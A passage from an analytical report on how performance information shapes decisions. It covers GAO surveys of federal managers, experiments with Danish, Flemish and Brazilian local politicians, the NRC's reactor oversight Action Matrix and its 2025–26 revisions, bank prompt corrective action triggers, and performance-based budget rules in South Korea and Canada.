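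Managers' use of performance information probably rose somewhat, but it is unclear whether the rise lasted, because GAO does not appear to have published a newer survey than the one from 2020. *Can Government Learn*, an article by the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, cites GAO as saying that managers use performance information more than they once did, but this claim probably still rests on the 2020 answers.

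### Practices that go with greater use

Many agencies hold what GAO calls data-driven reviews, regular meetings in which leaders and managers go through data on progress toward important goals. In 2020, managers whose programs were not subject to these reviews at all had an average index score of 3.21, compared with 4.33 for those whose programs were subject to them to a "very great extent." The gap is more than four times the rise between 2017 and 2020, and GAO found the same pattern in the 2017 survey.

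The gap does not show that reviews make managers use data, because agencies may choose to review programs that already have good data and interested managers. The comparison also covers only managers who knew about the reviews, and just 42 percent said they were at least somewhat familiar with them. Among managers whose programs were heavily reviewed, 87 percent said that agency leaders took an active part in the reviews, compared with 30 percent of those whose programs were reviewed little or not at all. An agency that held reviews without its leaders' active involvement might therefore get much less from them.

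GAO also tested 33 questions about management practices. Each was associated with a higher index score when tested alone, and nine still had a clear positive relationship when GAO put them all into one regression. The largest coefficient was 0.13, for managers who regularly shared performance information with people inside and outside the agency. Each step on the five-point scale was associated with an index score 0.12 higher for sharing an understanding with staff of how the measures were defined, and 0.10 higher for having meaningful measures.

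The full regression explained 80 percent of the variation in the index, which is unusually high for a survey of opinions. This is probably partly because the same people answered both sets of questions at one sitting. Someone inclined to tick "great extent" will tend to tick it for questions about both practices and use, so the two will rise together even if neither affects the other.

None of the questions about top leaders had a clear effect in this regression. This is only weak evidence against the importance of leadership, because GAO's index of use already partly measures it. One of the index's 11 questions is whether top leaders are committed to using performance information.

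Ellig (2009), in *Has GPRA Increased the Availability and Use of Performance Information?*, compared agencies using 46 agency averages from the 2000 and 2007 surveys. For six of nine purposes, agencies whose annual GPRA reports scored higher with the Mercatus Center had a larger share of managers who reported using performance information. A report score 10 points higher was associated with a 3.5 percentage point increase in the share who reported using it to set priorities. The published figure for allocating resources is 6.5 points, but it may be a misprint, because the coefficients for report quality and leadership are identical in that column of the results and in two of the three beside it.

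The data cannot really support Ellig's conclusion that GPRA had substantially increased the use of performance information. A well-run agency may both write good reports and use its data, without the reports having caused the use. The Mercatus scores for report quality also gave credit for evidence that an agency's leaders used performance information, so they already included some of what they were supposed to predict.

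Ellig found the largest effect for leadership, measured by the share of managers who said their leaders were strongly committed to achieving results. To isolate that effect, Ellig used two-stage least squares, the method that Gilmour and Lewis had tried on PART. To predict leadership independently, the method relied only on whether the government had certified the agency's system for linking senior executives' pay to performance. Certification had almost no relationship with leadership, so the estimate is little better than an ordinary correlation.

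In *Does Involvement in Performance Management Routines Encourage Performance Information Use?* (2012), Donald Moynihan and Stéphane Lavertu analyzed individual managers' answers to the same two surveys and judged the law less favorably. Managers who had been involved in GPRA or PART work were generally no more likely than others to use performance information to run their programs. The main exception was using it to refine measures and goals, which is largely part of the reporting process. Managers reported more use where leaders were committed to results, where supervisors led regular discussions of the data, and where it was clear what could be done about a poor figure.

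In these studies, managers use performance figures more often where leaders pay attention to them and people meet to discuss them. The studies differ on whether the reporting that GPRA requires adds anything. An agency could settle this by introducing reviews in randomly chosen programs and then comparing what managers decided in programs with and without them, instead of asking the managers.

### From managers to Congress

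Even if all the managers answered accurately, the surveys would show little about appropriations. A manager who says they use performance information to allocate resources may have moved two analysts between offices. Congress sets the program's total funding, and its members face different incentives. Ellig cites several scholars who thought GPRA had mostly affected how managers used information, not how Congress or the President did. Research on US states and other countries had also found that managers used performance figures but that these had little effect on legislators' budget decisions.

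In the average agency in 2000 and 2007, 24 percent of managers surveyed said that a lack of congressional support for using performance information in program or funding decisions hindered them, with agencies ranging from 8 to 47 percent. In agencies where more managers reported this problem, fewer described their own leaders as committed to results. Congress may therefore influence how agencies use performance data even when it doesn't use the data itself. But managers with indifferent leaders may also be more inclined to blame Congress.

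### The system in 2026

GAO's June 2026 audit examined how OMB and four agencies were carrying out the 2024 amendments to GPRA. The amendments wrote into law the annual reviews of strategic goals that OMB had previously required only through guidance.

GAO counted 15 requirements for these reviews and found that OMB's guidance fully covered 10. The guidance did not, for example, assign specific roles to agencies' chief data officers and evaluation officers, or direct agencies to involve outsiders who contribute to a goal. It also let agencies leave out results for a previous administration's goals in a transition year, an exception that is not in the law.

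OMB had done little with Performance.gov, the central website for federal results. It had archived the previous administration's material and posted a new management agenda with eight goals and 30 objectives, but had not said which of these were the cross-agency goals the law requires. GAO asked OMB questions in December 2025 and again in March 2026 but had received no answers by June.

None of the four agencies fully met the requirements:

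| Agency | Strategic review in 2025 | Written procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Yes | Covered 12 of 15 requirements |
| Treasury | No; it worked on goals for its next strategic plan | Covered 13 of 15 |
| General Services Administration | No; officials said OMB had told them not to hold one | A six-page general policy that barely mentions reviews |
| State | No; it was reorganizing | None for future reviews |

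The General Services Administration (GSA) had no document confirming OMB's instruction. Lori Atkinson of GAO said in a Federal News Network interview, *The government needs to do more to measure agency performance*, that Treasury and GSA had also held reviews in 2025. According to the audit, which relies on the agencies' own officials, they had not. Both planned to hold one in 2026, while State had set no date for one.

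GAO's findings from four selected agencies can't be generalized to the whole government. Its audit also measured compliance with procedures, and an agency could meet all 15 requirements without changing a decision. An agency that missed several could still hold a useful discussion. Homeland Security officials, for example, said their review had informed leaders' decisions about resources, although its procedures were incomplete. Still, regular reviews are among the practices most closely associated with the use of performance information, and three of the four agencies skipped a year.

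In a companion study, GAO asked 14 people about the cross-agency goals, which are four-year targets for problems that no single agency can solve. They were former OMB staff, former goal leaders and outside specialists, with experience across three administrations. People in all three groups thought the goals had helped agencies work together. They said progress came when senior leaders paid attention and career staff were involved early. Goals tended to lose momentum when a new President arrived, and changes in the measures made it hard to compare results over time.

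Participants discussed money mainly as something they needed to meet the goals. One called dedicated funding "a game changer," and others said steady funding and a clear leadership structure helped speed up infrastructure permits.

Participants also thought that oversight was weak because each congressional committee oversees its own agencies and nobody is clearly responsible for goals that span several agencies. Several suggested that OMB hold regular joint briefings for the appropriations committees and the committees that write program laws. One former goal leader recommended public scorecards, like the one Congress has used to grade agencies on information technology. Another warned that a scorecard tracking the wrong data would create work for agencies without showing whether anything had improved.

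## Experiments on how politicians respond to performance data

GAO's surveys record what managers say about their own use of figures, so they cannot show whether a figure changed anyone's decision. Experiments can come closer, because researchers divide officeholders at random into two groups and show a performance figure to only one group. The groups should otherwise be alike on average, so if their answers or actions then differ by more than chance would explain, the figure probably caused the difference. The experiments below involved local politicians in Denmark, Belgium and Brazil. None involved members of Congress or their staff, and none tested GPRA reports or PART ratings.

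### Telling councilors how their schools compare

Danish city councils are responsible for public schools. Nielsen and Baekgaard (2015), in *Performance Information, Blame Avoidance, and Politicians' Attitudes to Spending and Reform*, surveyed 844 councilors and gave a random selection of them accurate information about the schools in their own municipality. Each of these councilors learned whether exam grades there, adjusted for pupils' social backgrounds, were above, around or below the national average.

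All the councilors then said whether they wanted more or less spending on each of several services, including schools, bearing in mind that more for one would affect the others. They also rated, from 0 to 10, how much they agreed with a hypothetical merger of two schools that would save 4 to 8 percent of the schools' budget.

Councilors who learned that their schools were doing badly wanted to spend more on them, as did those who learned that their schools were doing well. Those with average schools wanted to spend less. Good results made councilors less willing to merge schools, but bad results had no clear effect on their willingness to do so.

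Nielsen (2013), in *Performance Information in Politics and Public Management*, explains most of this by politicians' wish to avoid blame. Voters care about schools, so a councilor who responded to poor grades by cutting funding would risk being blamed. Giving good schools more money lets politicians share the credit. For average schools, Nielsen's explanation is that limited budgets force councilors who favor both the best and the worst schools to take money from the middle. This last explanation is hard to accept, because each councilor was asked about only one municipality and had no better or worse one to fund.

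*Rational Planning and Politicians' Attitudes to Spending and Reform* repeated the experiment with 1,484 councilors in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The study used a different figure, a municipality's ability to provide primary school places for its own children, and told councilors whether theirs was in the best, middle or worst third. The table compares the results, with p-values for Flanders.

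| What councilors learned | School spending, Denmark | School spending, Flanders | Merging schools, Denmark | Merging schools, Flanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low performance | More | More (0.08) | No clear effect | No clear effect (0.90) |
| Average performance | Less | More (0.05) | No clear effect | Less willing (0.10) |
| High performance | More | No clear effect (0.15) | Less willing | Less willing (0.07) |

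Only three of the six results match, and none of the Flemish ones is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The effects were moderate. If half of the councilors in a badly ranked Flemish municipality would otherwise have asked for more school spending, the estimate implies that about 58 percent would do so after learning the ranking. A high ranking lowered support for the merger by about 0.4 points on the 10-point scale. The effect on councilors' beliefs was clearer. Those who saw a low ranking rated their municipality's primary education significantly worse than those who saw none.

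The Flemish study also tested an idea behind GPRA, that figures should matter more when they measure progress toward a goal that politicians have formally adopted. In 92 of the 225 municipalities, the strategic plan included expanding municipal education. Councilors there were more willing to spend on schools, but the ranking did not have a stronger effect on them than on other councilors. (A council that already cares about schools may well both adopt the goal and want to spend more, so the goal itself need not have had any effect.)

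The Danish pattern suggests another way the PART studies could have missed a real effect. If legislators gave more money to both the best and the worst programs, the studies' fitted lines would be nearly flat. This is only a possibility, because the Flemish results don't show the same pattern.

### Misreading unwelcome figures

Councilors in both studies received a simple verdict, such as "the worst third." Politicians often have to work out the verdict from a table, and they may do so less accurately when they dislike the answer. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 954 Danish city councilors, 39 percent of the country's total.

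The councilors first answered questions about whether public or private organizations should provide public services. Later in the survey, some of them saw fictitious figures on how many parents were satisfied with two schools:

| | Satisfied parents | Dissatisfied parents | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| First school | 107 | 32 | 77% |
| Second school | 47 | 9 | 84% |

The councilors did not see the last column. They had to choose the better school, and anyone who looked only at the number of satisfied parents would choose the wrong one. Other councilors saw similar figures about road maintenance.

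When the suppliers were called A and B, between 73 and 77 percent of councilors chose correctly, and their views on private provision made no clear difference. Other councilors saw the same numbers with the labels "public" and "private." Their estimated success rates depended heavily on whether they liked the answer:

| Better supplier in the table | Correct among the strongest supporters of private provision | Correct among the strongest supporters of public provision |
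|---|---|---|
| Private school | 98% | 56% |
| Public school | 42% | 92% |
| Private road company | 89% | 38% |
| Public road supplier | 61% | 84% |

The effect of the labels was statistically significant in every case except the last. When Baekgaard and colleagues gave the same test to 1,006 Danish citizens, they found a similar bias about schools but not about roads. Overall, the politicians did not do clearly better or worse than the citizens.

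This is strong evidence that political views can distort even simple arithmetic, but the test made mistakes easy. The answers had no consequences, and "don't know" was not an option, so a councilor who didn't divide 47 by 56 had to guess, and the labels were the obvious basis for a guess. Printing the percentages would probably have prevented many of the errors, but Christensen and Moynihan point out that people also play down the importance of information that doesn't support the conclusion they want. A councilor might accept the 84 percent figure but decide that parents' satisfaction is a poor guide to a school's quality.

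Baekgaard and colleagues expected more evidence to reduce the bias. In a third experiment, councilors compared a public and a private provider of rehabilitation after injuries, using figures for one, three or five kinds of treatment. One provider did better for every treatment, succeeding with about 83 percent of patients compared with 75 percent for the other.

When the private provider was better, the gap in correct answers between the councilors who most liked that result and those who most disliked it grew from 28 to 50 percentage points as the number of lines rose from one to five. This growth was statistically significant, but the similar growth when the public provider was better was not. Most of the change came from councilors who liked the result, whose success rate rose from 77 to 92 percent. The estimated rate for those who disliked it fell from about 50 to 42 percent, which could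 easily be chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that extra figures failed to persuade opponents than that they made opponents worse at reading them.

It also tested only one kind of additional evidence. Every new line repeated the same advantage and gave the councilors another calculation to do. Better evidence, or the same evidence from a source they trusted, might have worked differently. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, team members Dahlmann and Petersen expect evidence to affect political attitudes eventually, because few politicians can stay credible while denying clear facts for years. The survey was conducted only once, so it could not test this.

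### Brazilian mayors and reminder letters

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, gave Brazilian politicians research on what a policy would achieve, rather than performance data. They also measured whether municipalities adopted the policy, not just politicians' attitudes.

In the first of their two experiments, 764 municipal officials, about half of them mayors, estimated how much an early childhood program would raise children's test scores in their own municipality. They could then bid for the results of a real evaluation. Each official had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and offered 45 of them on average, worth roughly $36. Nearly all offered something. After seeing a result, the average official revised the estimate like this:

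new estimate = 0.68 × old estimate + 0.32 × result of the study

An official who expected a gain of 0.40 standard deviations (the usual unit for test scores) and then read about a gain of 0.10 would lower their estimate to about 0.30. Officials gave more weight to larger studies, though the extra weight was probably less than the difference in size justified. About 28 percent didn't change their estimates, partly because they could answer only in steps of 0.1.

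Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials favored results matching their existing opinions. This is compatible with the Danish findings because the two teams tested different things. The Brazilian officials received a single number that needed no calculation, and early childhood programs may divide politicians less than private schools do.

The second experiment took place at a convention for newly elected mayors in late 2016. Hjort and colleagues randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The presenter described several randomized trials, showed a sample letter and handed out a short summary. About 38 percent of the invited mayors attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they were sending reminders.

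The rate in the control group was 32 percent. Attending the session raised it by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points, so the result is just short of statistical significance at the 5 percent level. The estimate for finance staff, who had less reason than the mayors to give a flattering answer, was almost the same but less precise.

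The 10-point effect applies to mayors who came because of the invitation. The effect of the invitation itself was smaller:

effect of inviting a mayor ≈ share who attend × effect of attending = 0.38 × 10.3 ≈ 4 points

Inviting 100 mayors therefore led about four more municipalities to send reminders. That is a good result for a short talk, but it is far from politicians generally adopting whatever the evidence supports.

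It is also unclear how much the evidence itself mattered. The session may have worked by giving mayors the idea or by reminding them about unpaid taxes. Attendance did not increase the use of financial incentives for paying, another common tax policy, which is evidence against the reminder explanation. More than a year later, mayors who attended and their tax officials also had more accurate beliefs about the letters' effect. But Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a plain recommendation from the same people might have worked just as well.

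### Why Congress looks different

If a short message can change what politicians want, and perhaps what they do, it is puzzling that Moynihan found no discussion in thousands of pages of congressional documents in which legislators used performance information themselves. Part of the answer is probably attention. An experimenter picks one figure and makes sure the politician sees it, while Congress receives reports from two dozen major agencies, each with many targets. If one legislator in ten sees a figure and it changes the views of one in ten of those, only one in a hundred changes position. (These numbers are hypothetical.)

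Politicians can be poorly informed even about services they are responsible for. Blesse, Lergetporer and colleagues (2023) found that members of German state parliaments misjudged how well their own state's education system performed. Politicians do seem to notice published figures when the subject is narrower. Hansen (2023), in *Does performance information receive political attention?*, compared pupils' test scores with more than 6,000 minutes of meetings of Danish municipal school committees and found that politicians paid attention to poor results. The study covered real meetings, though it was not an experiment. A school committee follows only one service, so its task is much easier than an appropriations subcommittee's.

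Inattention cannot explain everything, however. The appropriations staff who complained to GAO had looked at the new performance budgets and disliked them because they wanted figures on workload and unit costs. The Brazilian mayors heard what a specific action would achieve, including an estimate that letters raised tax compliance by about 12 percent. A GPRA report, by contrast, usually describes how a program did last year, which doesn't show whether it should get more money or less.

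How hard it is to act on the evidence probably matters too. Reminder letters are cheap and bring in revenue, and few people have reason to fight them. Cutting a weak program takes money from people who will notice. The councilors' answers fit this explanation, since bad results made them favor more spending, which is popular, but not a school merger, which would anger parents. None of these studies gave politicians the same evidence and varied how hard it was to act on, so they do not measure how much the difficulty matters.

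Partisanship is a weaker explanation for the silence in Congress. Biased reading can explain why a figure fails to change an opponent's mind, but the side that likes the figure should still quote it, as the White House did with Job Corps' cost per graduate. If partisanship were the main obstacle, the congressional record should contain many one-sided citations. Partisanship may have mattered more for PART, where the White House's name on a rating could have affected Democrats much as the word "private" affected some Danish councilors. Stakeholders' arguments can also affect how officials use performance data, as *Biases and Governing* (Moynihan and Nielsen, 2015) reported from an experiment with elected officials.

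Finally, a stated attitude is much easier to change than a budget. A councilor can tick "more" for schools without finding the money or winning a majority. A Brazilian mayor can order reminder letters directly, but a member of the House has one vote in 435 and usually has to vote on a whole spending bill. The reminder letters were the only real policy decision that any of these experiments measured, and they required no appropriation. The experiments show that a performance figure can change some of the opinions that go into a budget, but not that it can change the budget itself.

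### What the experiments imply for AI results

None of these experiments used the results of AI safety evaluations, so any application to them is a guess. The Danish work suggests that legislators might calculate less carefully when the answer favors regulation they oppose. For example, a hypothetical evaluation might report that a model completed 9 of 56 attempted cyberattacks with its safeguards on and 32 of 139 with them off. Legislators would have to calculate the rates, 16 and 23 percent, to compare them. Researchers could test for this effect by giving some legislators a table that names the developer or a proposed law, and others the same table without the name. The Brazilian work suggests adding another group that would also learn about a specific, affordable response and how much it would reduce the risk.

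## Systems in which a bad figure triggers action

Congress and OMB could ignore a bad GPRA figure without breaking a law or explaining themselves. A trigger rule removes some of that freedom by fixing in advance what an overseer must do when a reported figure crosses a threshold. US nuclear and bank regulators work partly under such rules, and South Korea tried one in its budget. The rules get regulators to act, but they work much less well when the figure behind the trigger is late or measures the wrong thing.

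### From colors to inspections

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects commercial reactors in the United States. In 2000 it adopted the Reactor Oversight Process, which grades plants in colors, replacing a rating method that many people considered subjective and inconsistent. Some colors come from performance indicators that operators report every quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation and the rate at which coolant leaks. The others come from NRC inspectors' findings, each about a particular failing.

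In the NRC's *ROP Framework*, a Green indicator is within the expected range and a Red one signals a significant loss of safety margin, with White and Yellow in between. The NRC rates inspection findings Green for very low safety significance, White for low to moderate, Yellow for substantial and Red for high. Inspectors screen out findings that clearly add little risk, and the NRC analyzes the rest more thoroughly before choosing a color.

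The NRC then looks up the plant's colors in a table called the Action Matrix. *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2021), a chapter of the NRC's inspection manual, describes the table's five columns. Until the agency changed the rules in 2026, they worked roughly as follows.

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results | Carries out the standard inspections that every plant gets |
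| 2 | One or two White results in one broad area, such as reactor safety | Adds an inspection of how the operator explained and fixed the problem |
| 3 | One Yellow result, or three White ones in one area | Adds a wider inspection and a public meeting with a senior regional official |
| 4 | One Red result, several Yellow ones, or serious problems that persist | Adds its most extensive inspection and puts the operator's commitments in a letter; may order a shutdown |
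| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the operator can run the plant safely | Orders a shutdown |

The matrix leaves room for judgment, especially in Column 5, which has no numerical threshold. In Column 4, most of the harsher measures are optional. Managers can also depart from the matrix, but the agency's most senior staff official must approve each departure and inform the commissioners.

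The NRC also uses the matrix to shift resources without a vote in Congress. Regional managers assign inspectors according to it, and the NRC bills plants for inspection work at their sites, so a plant with worse results gets more inspection and pays higher fees.

### The accident at Arkansas Nuclear One

On March 31, 2013, a temporary crane collapsed at Arkansas Nuclear One, a two-reactor plant, while moving a 525-ton component. The falling load killed one worker, injured eight and cut Unit 1 off from its normal outside power supply for six days. It also broke a water pipe, which flooded parts of the turbine building. Unit 2, which had been running at full power, shut down automatically. *Role of Regulation in Nuclear Plant Safety #11*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticizes the NRC, describes what happened next.

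The NRC sent a special inspection team, which reported ten issues for follow-up that June. But both reactors stayed in Column 1 for more than a year, because the NRC had not yet decided how significant the issues were. In March 2014 the NRC proposed a Red finding for Unit 1 and a Yellow one for Unit 2.

The owner objected to both colors, which depended on how likely it was that the accident could have led to core damage. The table shows the competing estimates.

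| | NRC's first estimate | Owner's estimate | Final color |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 in 2,600 (Red) | 1 in 208,000 (White) | Yellow |
| Unit 2 | 1 in 36,000 (Yellow) | 1 in 556,000 (White) | Yellow |

Depending on these calculations, Unit 1 would go into Column 2 (for a White finding), Column 3 (Yellow) or Column 4 (Red). The NRC's and the owner's estimates for Unit 1 differed by a factor of about 80, mainly because they disagreed about whether workers could have cooled the reactor by other means if the emergency generators had failed. The NRC accepted the owner's argument that the water would have taken 115 hours, not 96, to boil down far enough to expose the core. It lowered its estimate by about a third and changed the finding to Yellow. In June 2014, nearly 15 months after the accident, it moved both reactors to Column 3.

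The NRC later added a finding about poor flood protection, and on March 4, 2015, it moved the plant to Column 4, as its spokesman Dricks (2016) recounts. A comprehensive inspection followed in early 2016. The plant did not return to Column 1 until the summer of 2018.

The Union of Concerned Scientists criticizes the NRC for taking so long and argues that the Yellow findings were harsh compared with the colors the NRC usually gave to power failures at other plants. Both complaints seem fair, although the plant was not neglected while it was in Column 1, since the special team had arrived soon after the accident. The delay is partly a result of the trigger. When a color determines how much inspection an operator will face for years, the operator has good reason to contest it, and the regulator needs an analysis it can defend.

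### Davis-Besse stayed Green

Unlike in Arkansas, the NRC had no accident to investigate at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the indicators did not reveal a serious danger there. In March 2002 the plant's operator, FirstEnergy, found that leaking boric acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC later estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that the lid could have failed within another 2 to 13 months of operation. GAO's *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Plant* reports that the plant had received only Green results since the Reactor Oversight Process began.

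One of the indicators measured coolant leakage. The NRC allowed up to 1 gallon per minute from unidentified sources. At Davis-Besse the rate had historically been about 0.06 gallons per minute or less, but after repairs in 1999 it settled between 0.15 and 0.25. The NRC knew about the increase but did not pursue it aggressively, because the rate was still far below the limit. FirstEnergy later estimated that the crack beside the hole had leaked only 0.025 gallons per minute, a fortieth of the limit.

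A rule that compared the leakage with the plant's own history might have prompted an earlier search. For example, if the NRC had required an explanation whenever leakage stayed at double its usual level, Davis-Besse would have had to give one. Such a rule would also have produced false alarms, because the measurements were so imprecise that the daily estimate was sometimes negative.

Inspectors had other clues. Workers had to clean boric acid from the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, though the coolers had seldom needed cleaning before then. Rust particles clogged the radiation monitors' filters. NRC inspection reports mentioned some of these problems in 1999, but from 2000 the new process kept issues the agency considered minor out of the reports. GAO also found that plants with a good reputation got much less attention at the regional meetings where officials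 assessed them.

The NRC might have missed the hole under its old system too. Its inspectors did not know what the rust and acid meant, and it had rated Davis-Besse a good performer before 2000. But the limit on leakage gave officials a reason to stop asking questions. When regulators must act on any figure above a threshold, they can easily come to assume that everything below it is fine.

The plant's paperwork was also unreliable. According to work orders and later company reports, FirstEnergy had cleaned the reactor lid during the 2000 refueling, but it had not finished the job. An inspector who relied on these records would have been misled, though GAO's account does not show that anyone falsified them to protect the plant's rating.

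### Loosening the rule in 2025 and 2026

The NRC is now relaxing both the rules that trigger action and the inspections that produce the findings. A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, required the agency to look for efficiencies in its oversight, and an executive order in May 2025 directed it to reduce "unnecessary burdens." The following month, the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) proposed two changes to the Action Matrix. A White finding would no longer count if the operator had identified the problem itself, and several White results would no longer be enough to place a plant in Column 3.

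There is a good argument for the first change. If finding a fault brings an operator extra inspections, the rule punishes it for looking. The NRC's staff thought an exemption would encourage operators to find and fix problems before safety equipment was needed. They estimated that operators had identified about 20 percent of White findings in the previous decade, though the old reports often didn't make clear who had found the problem. The exemption also gives operators and inspectors a new reason to dispute who found a problem first.

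To support the second change, the staff pointed out that no plant had reached Column 3 through accumulated White results since 2015. Commissioner Crowell disagreed, writing in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045* that this could mean the program was "working as intended." Operators may have been careful to avoid a third White finding because they knew what would follow. We can't tell from the record, because the count would be zero whether the threshold deterred operators or they would never have crossed it anyway. The commissioners adopted both changes in January 2026, in the memorandum *Staff Requirements* (2026).

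The cuts to inspection are larger. In February 2026 the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) proposed changes that, together with others already under way, would reduce direct inspection hours by 38 percent. For a typical site with two reactors, that would mean going from about 2,010 hours a year to about 1,250. The staff justified this by the industry's improved record:

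- The average number of indicators worse than Green was 86 percent lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014.
- The average number of findings worse than Green fell by about 70 percent after 2014.
- The yearly number of "accident sequence precursors," events or equipment failures that could have been steps toward an accident, fell by about 60 percent over 25 years.
- Unplanned shutdowns have run at about half their original rate since 2020, despite a slight rise in 2023 and 2024.

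The fall in bad indicators could in principle reflect operators getting better at managing the indicators. The count of precursors is stronger evidence that plants became safer, because the NRC assesses precursors separately from the colors and has kept its criteria fairly constant. Unplanned shutdowns are also hard to hide. The findings are weaker evidence, since the NRC acknowledges that some of their decline came from changes to the thresholds for security findings. Together, the figures make it likely that plants became safer, but they don't show how much of the improvement depended on the inspections that the NRC is now cutting.

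The procedures that the staff proposed to drop included the one for checking the indicators that operators report. Inspectors had found few violations with it, and very few of the errors would have moved a plant to another column. The staff planned to move its important parts into other inspections. That may well be enough, but the low error rate comes from a period when operators knew that inspectors would check.

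The commissioners approved the overhaul in March 2026, in a second memorandum titled *Staff Requirements* (2026). They asked for a later assessment of the combined effects and said that the agency could readjust its inspections if safety declined significantly. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* says that inspectors will document fewer findings of very low significance, although operators must still correct the problems. Most of the early clues at Davis-Besse were the kind that inspectors considered minor.

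The NRC is also changing how it tests security. Its teams have led mock attacks on plants to test their guards, but in April 2026 the commissioners decided to phase out these NRC-led drills by 2028, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Operators will then lead the drills while the NRC observes. The advocacy group's response, *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), objected to the loss of an independent test. An operator that runs its own drill has some interest in making it easy, though how much this matters will depend largely on how closely the NRC watches.

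The agency had meanwhile reduced its checks on the oversight process. In April 2025, the commissioners suspended parts of the annual self-assessment for 2024 and 2025 because the ADVANCE Act already required a similar review, according to an earlier memorandum, *Staff Requirements* (2025).

### Banks and the late warning

Bank regulators used to have wide discretion over troubled banks, and they often used it leniently. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) judged that they should have taken stronger measures in 37 of the 72 cases it reviewed. After many lenders failed in the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, Congress limited this discretion through a 1991 law, now *12 U.S.C. § 1831o*. Under it, regulators "shall" take "prompt corrective action" to resolve banks' problems at the least possible long-term loss to the deposit insurance fund, which covers insured depositors when a bank fails.

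The trigger is a bank's capital, roughly the value of what it owns minus what it owes. Capital absorbs losses before they reach depositors. Regulators compare it with the bank's assets in several ways, the simplest of which is the leverage ratio:

leverage ratio = capital / total assets

Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets and $5 million in capital, a ratio of 5 percent. Under the thresholds that applied in the 2008 crisis, it could count as well capitalized if its other ratios were high enough. If it then writes off $1.2 million in bad loans, its capital falls to $3.8 million and its assets to $98.8 million. Its ratio is now 3.8 percent, and banks below 4 percent were classed as undercapitalized.

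An undercapitalized bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital. Regulators impose tighter restrictions as its capital ratios fall further and can require it to dismiss managers. Once the bank's tangible equity, a stricter measure of capital, falls to 2 percent of its assets, regulators must close it within 90 days unless they document why another course would cost the insurance fund less.

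GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) examined how this worked from 2006 through September 2010, a period in which 569 banks became undercapitalized or worse and 295 banks failed. Of the failed banks, 270 (92 percent) had triggered the rule before failing, but often too late for it to save the bank or protect the fund. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less. Of the 299 banks that triggered the rule but did not fail, 223 were still undercapitalized or on the regulators' list of problem banks at the end of the period, and only 30 were open and neither undercapitalized nor on the list.

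All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 percent for the 25 banks that failed without setting off the trigger. After controlling for the banks' condition, GAO found that banks that had gone through the process cost the fund 1 to 3 percentage points less, but the difference could be due to chance.

The size of these losses suggests how misleading the capital figures were. A bank that still reported capital of 4 percent could soon afterward fail with losses of more than a quarter of its assets. Some of the loss arises because a failed bank's assets sell cheaply, but much of it had probably occurred before the bank failed. Borrowers stop paying before a bank writes off their loans, and only the write-off reduces its capital. GAO had called capital a lagging indicator in a 1991 study, months before Congress based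 the rule on it.

Other measures gave better warning than the capital trigger. In GAO's model, a large rise (one standard deviation) in loans that borrowers had stopped repaying raised a bank's chance of failing within a year from about 2.8 to 7.8 percent. Some banks later failed without setting off the capital trigger. In early 2008, the full model put their average risk of failure at about 20 percent, compared with 3 percent for healthy banks.

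The regulators also had early warning, since more than 80 percent of the failed banks had been on a watch list, for more than a year on average. GAO found that regulators often took no enforcement action, or acted only in the final days before a bank failed or triggered the rule. They had the authority to intervene earlier but were not required to. This is fairly strong evidence for having a trigger and for basing it on more than capital.

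GAO's comparison of losses may understate what the rule achieved. Officials told GAO that many banks kept extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, and a bank that survived for that reason would not appear among the failures. The rule also helped state regulators close banks despite heavy pressure to wait. Still, GAO recommended that regulators consider adding triggers to force earlier action, and 23 of the 29 specialists it surveyed agreed that the system needed changing.

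The bank failures of 2023 showed the same weakness but happened faster. Silicon Valley Bank reported capital well above the thresholds until it failed on March 10. Rising interest rates had reduced the market value of its bonds, but the rules let it exclude most of those losses from its regulatory capital. Customers withdrew about $42 billion in a single day. Banks report their capital quarterly, so a trigger based on those reports could not have taken effect during a run that took hours. As in 2008, supervisors knew about problems that the capital ratios did not yet reflect, and they had already raised many concerns about how the bank managed its risks.

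### Cutting budgets by rating

In 2005 South Korea adapted PART for its own budget. Each year, ministries scored about a third of their programs with a standard questionnaire, and the central budget ministry reviewed the scores. A program rated "ineffective" was supposed to lose at least 10 percent of its budget. OMB's ratings were associated with the President's budget requests, but OMB never had such a rule.

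Under such a rule, ratings can change budgets without improving them, since a program may score badly because it has too little money. The budget ministry could spare such programs, but each exception would bring back the discretion the rule was meant to limit. Korean ministries also had a strong reason to score themselves generously and choose targets they were sure to meet. The central review was the main protection against this, but the reviewers knew much less about each program than the people who ran it.

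Canada tried a different rule in its strategic reviews, which began in 2007. Each department had to examine all its programs over several years and identify the 5 percent of its spending that went to the lowest-priority and worst-performing programs. A department gained nothing by inflating every program's score, because it still had to identify the lowest 5 percent. But it chose which programs to offer, and could deliberately offer a popular one that ministers would refuse to cut.

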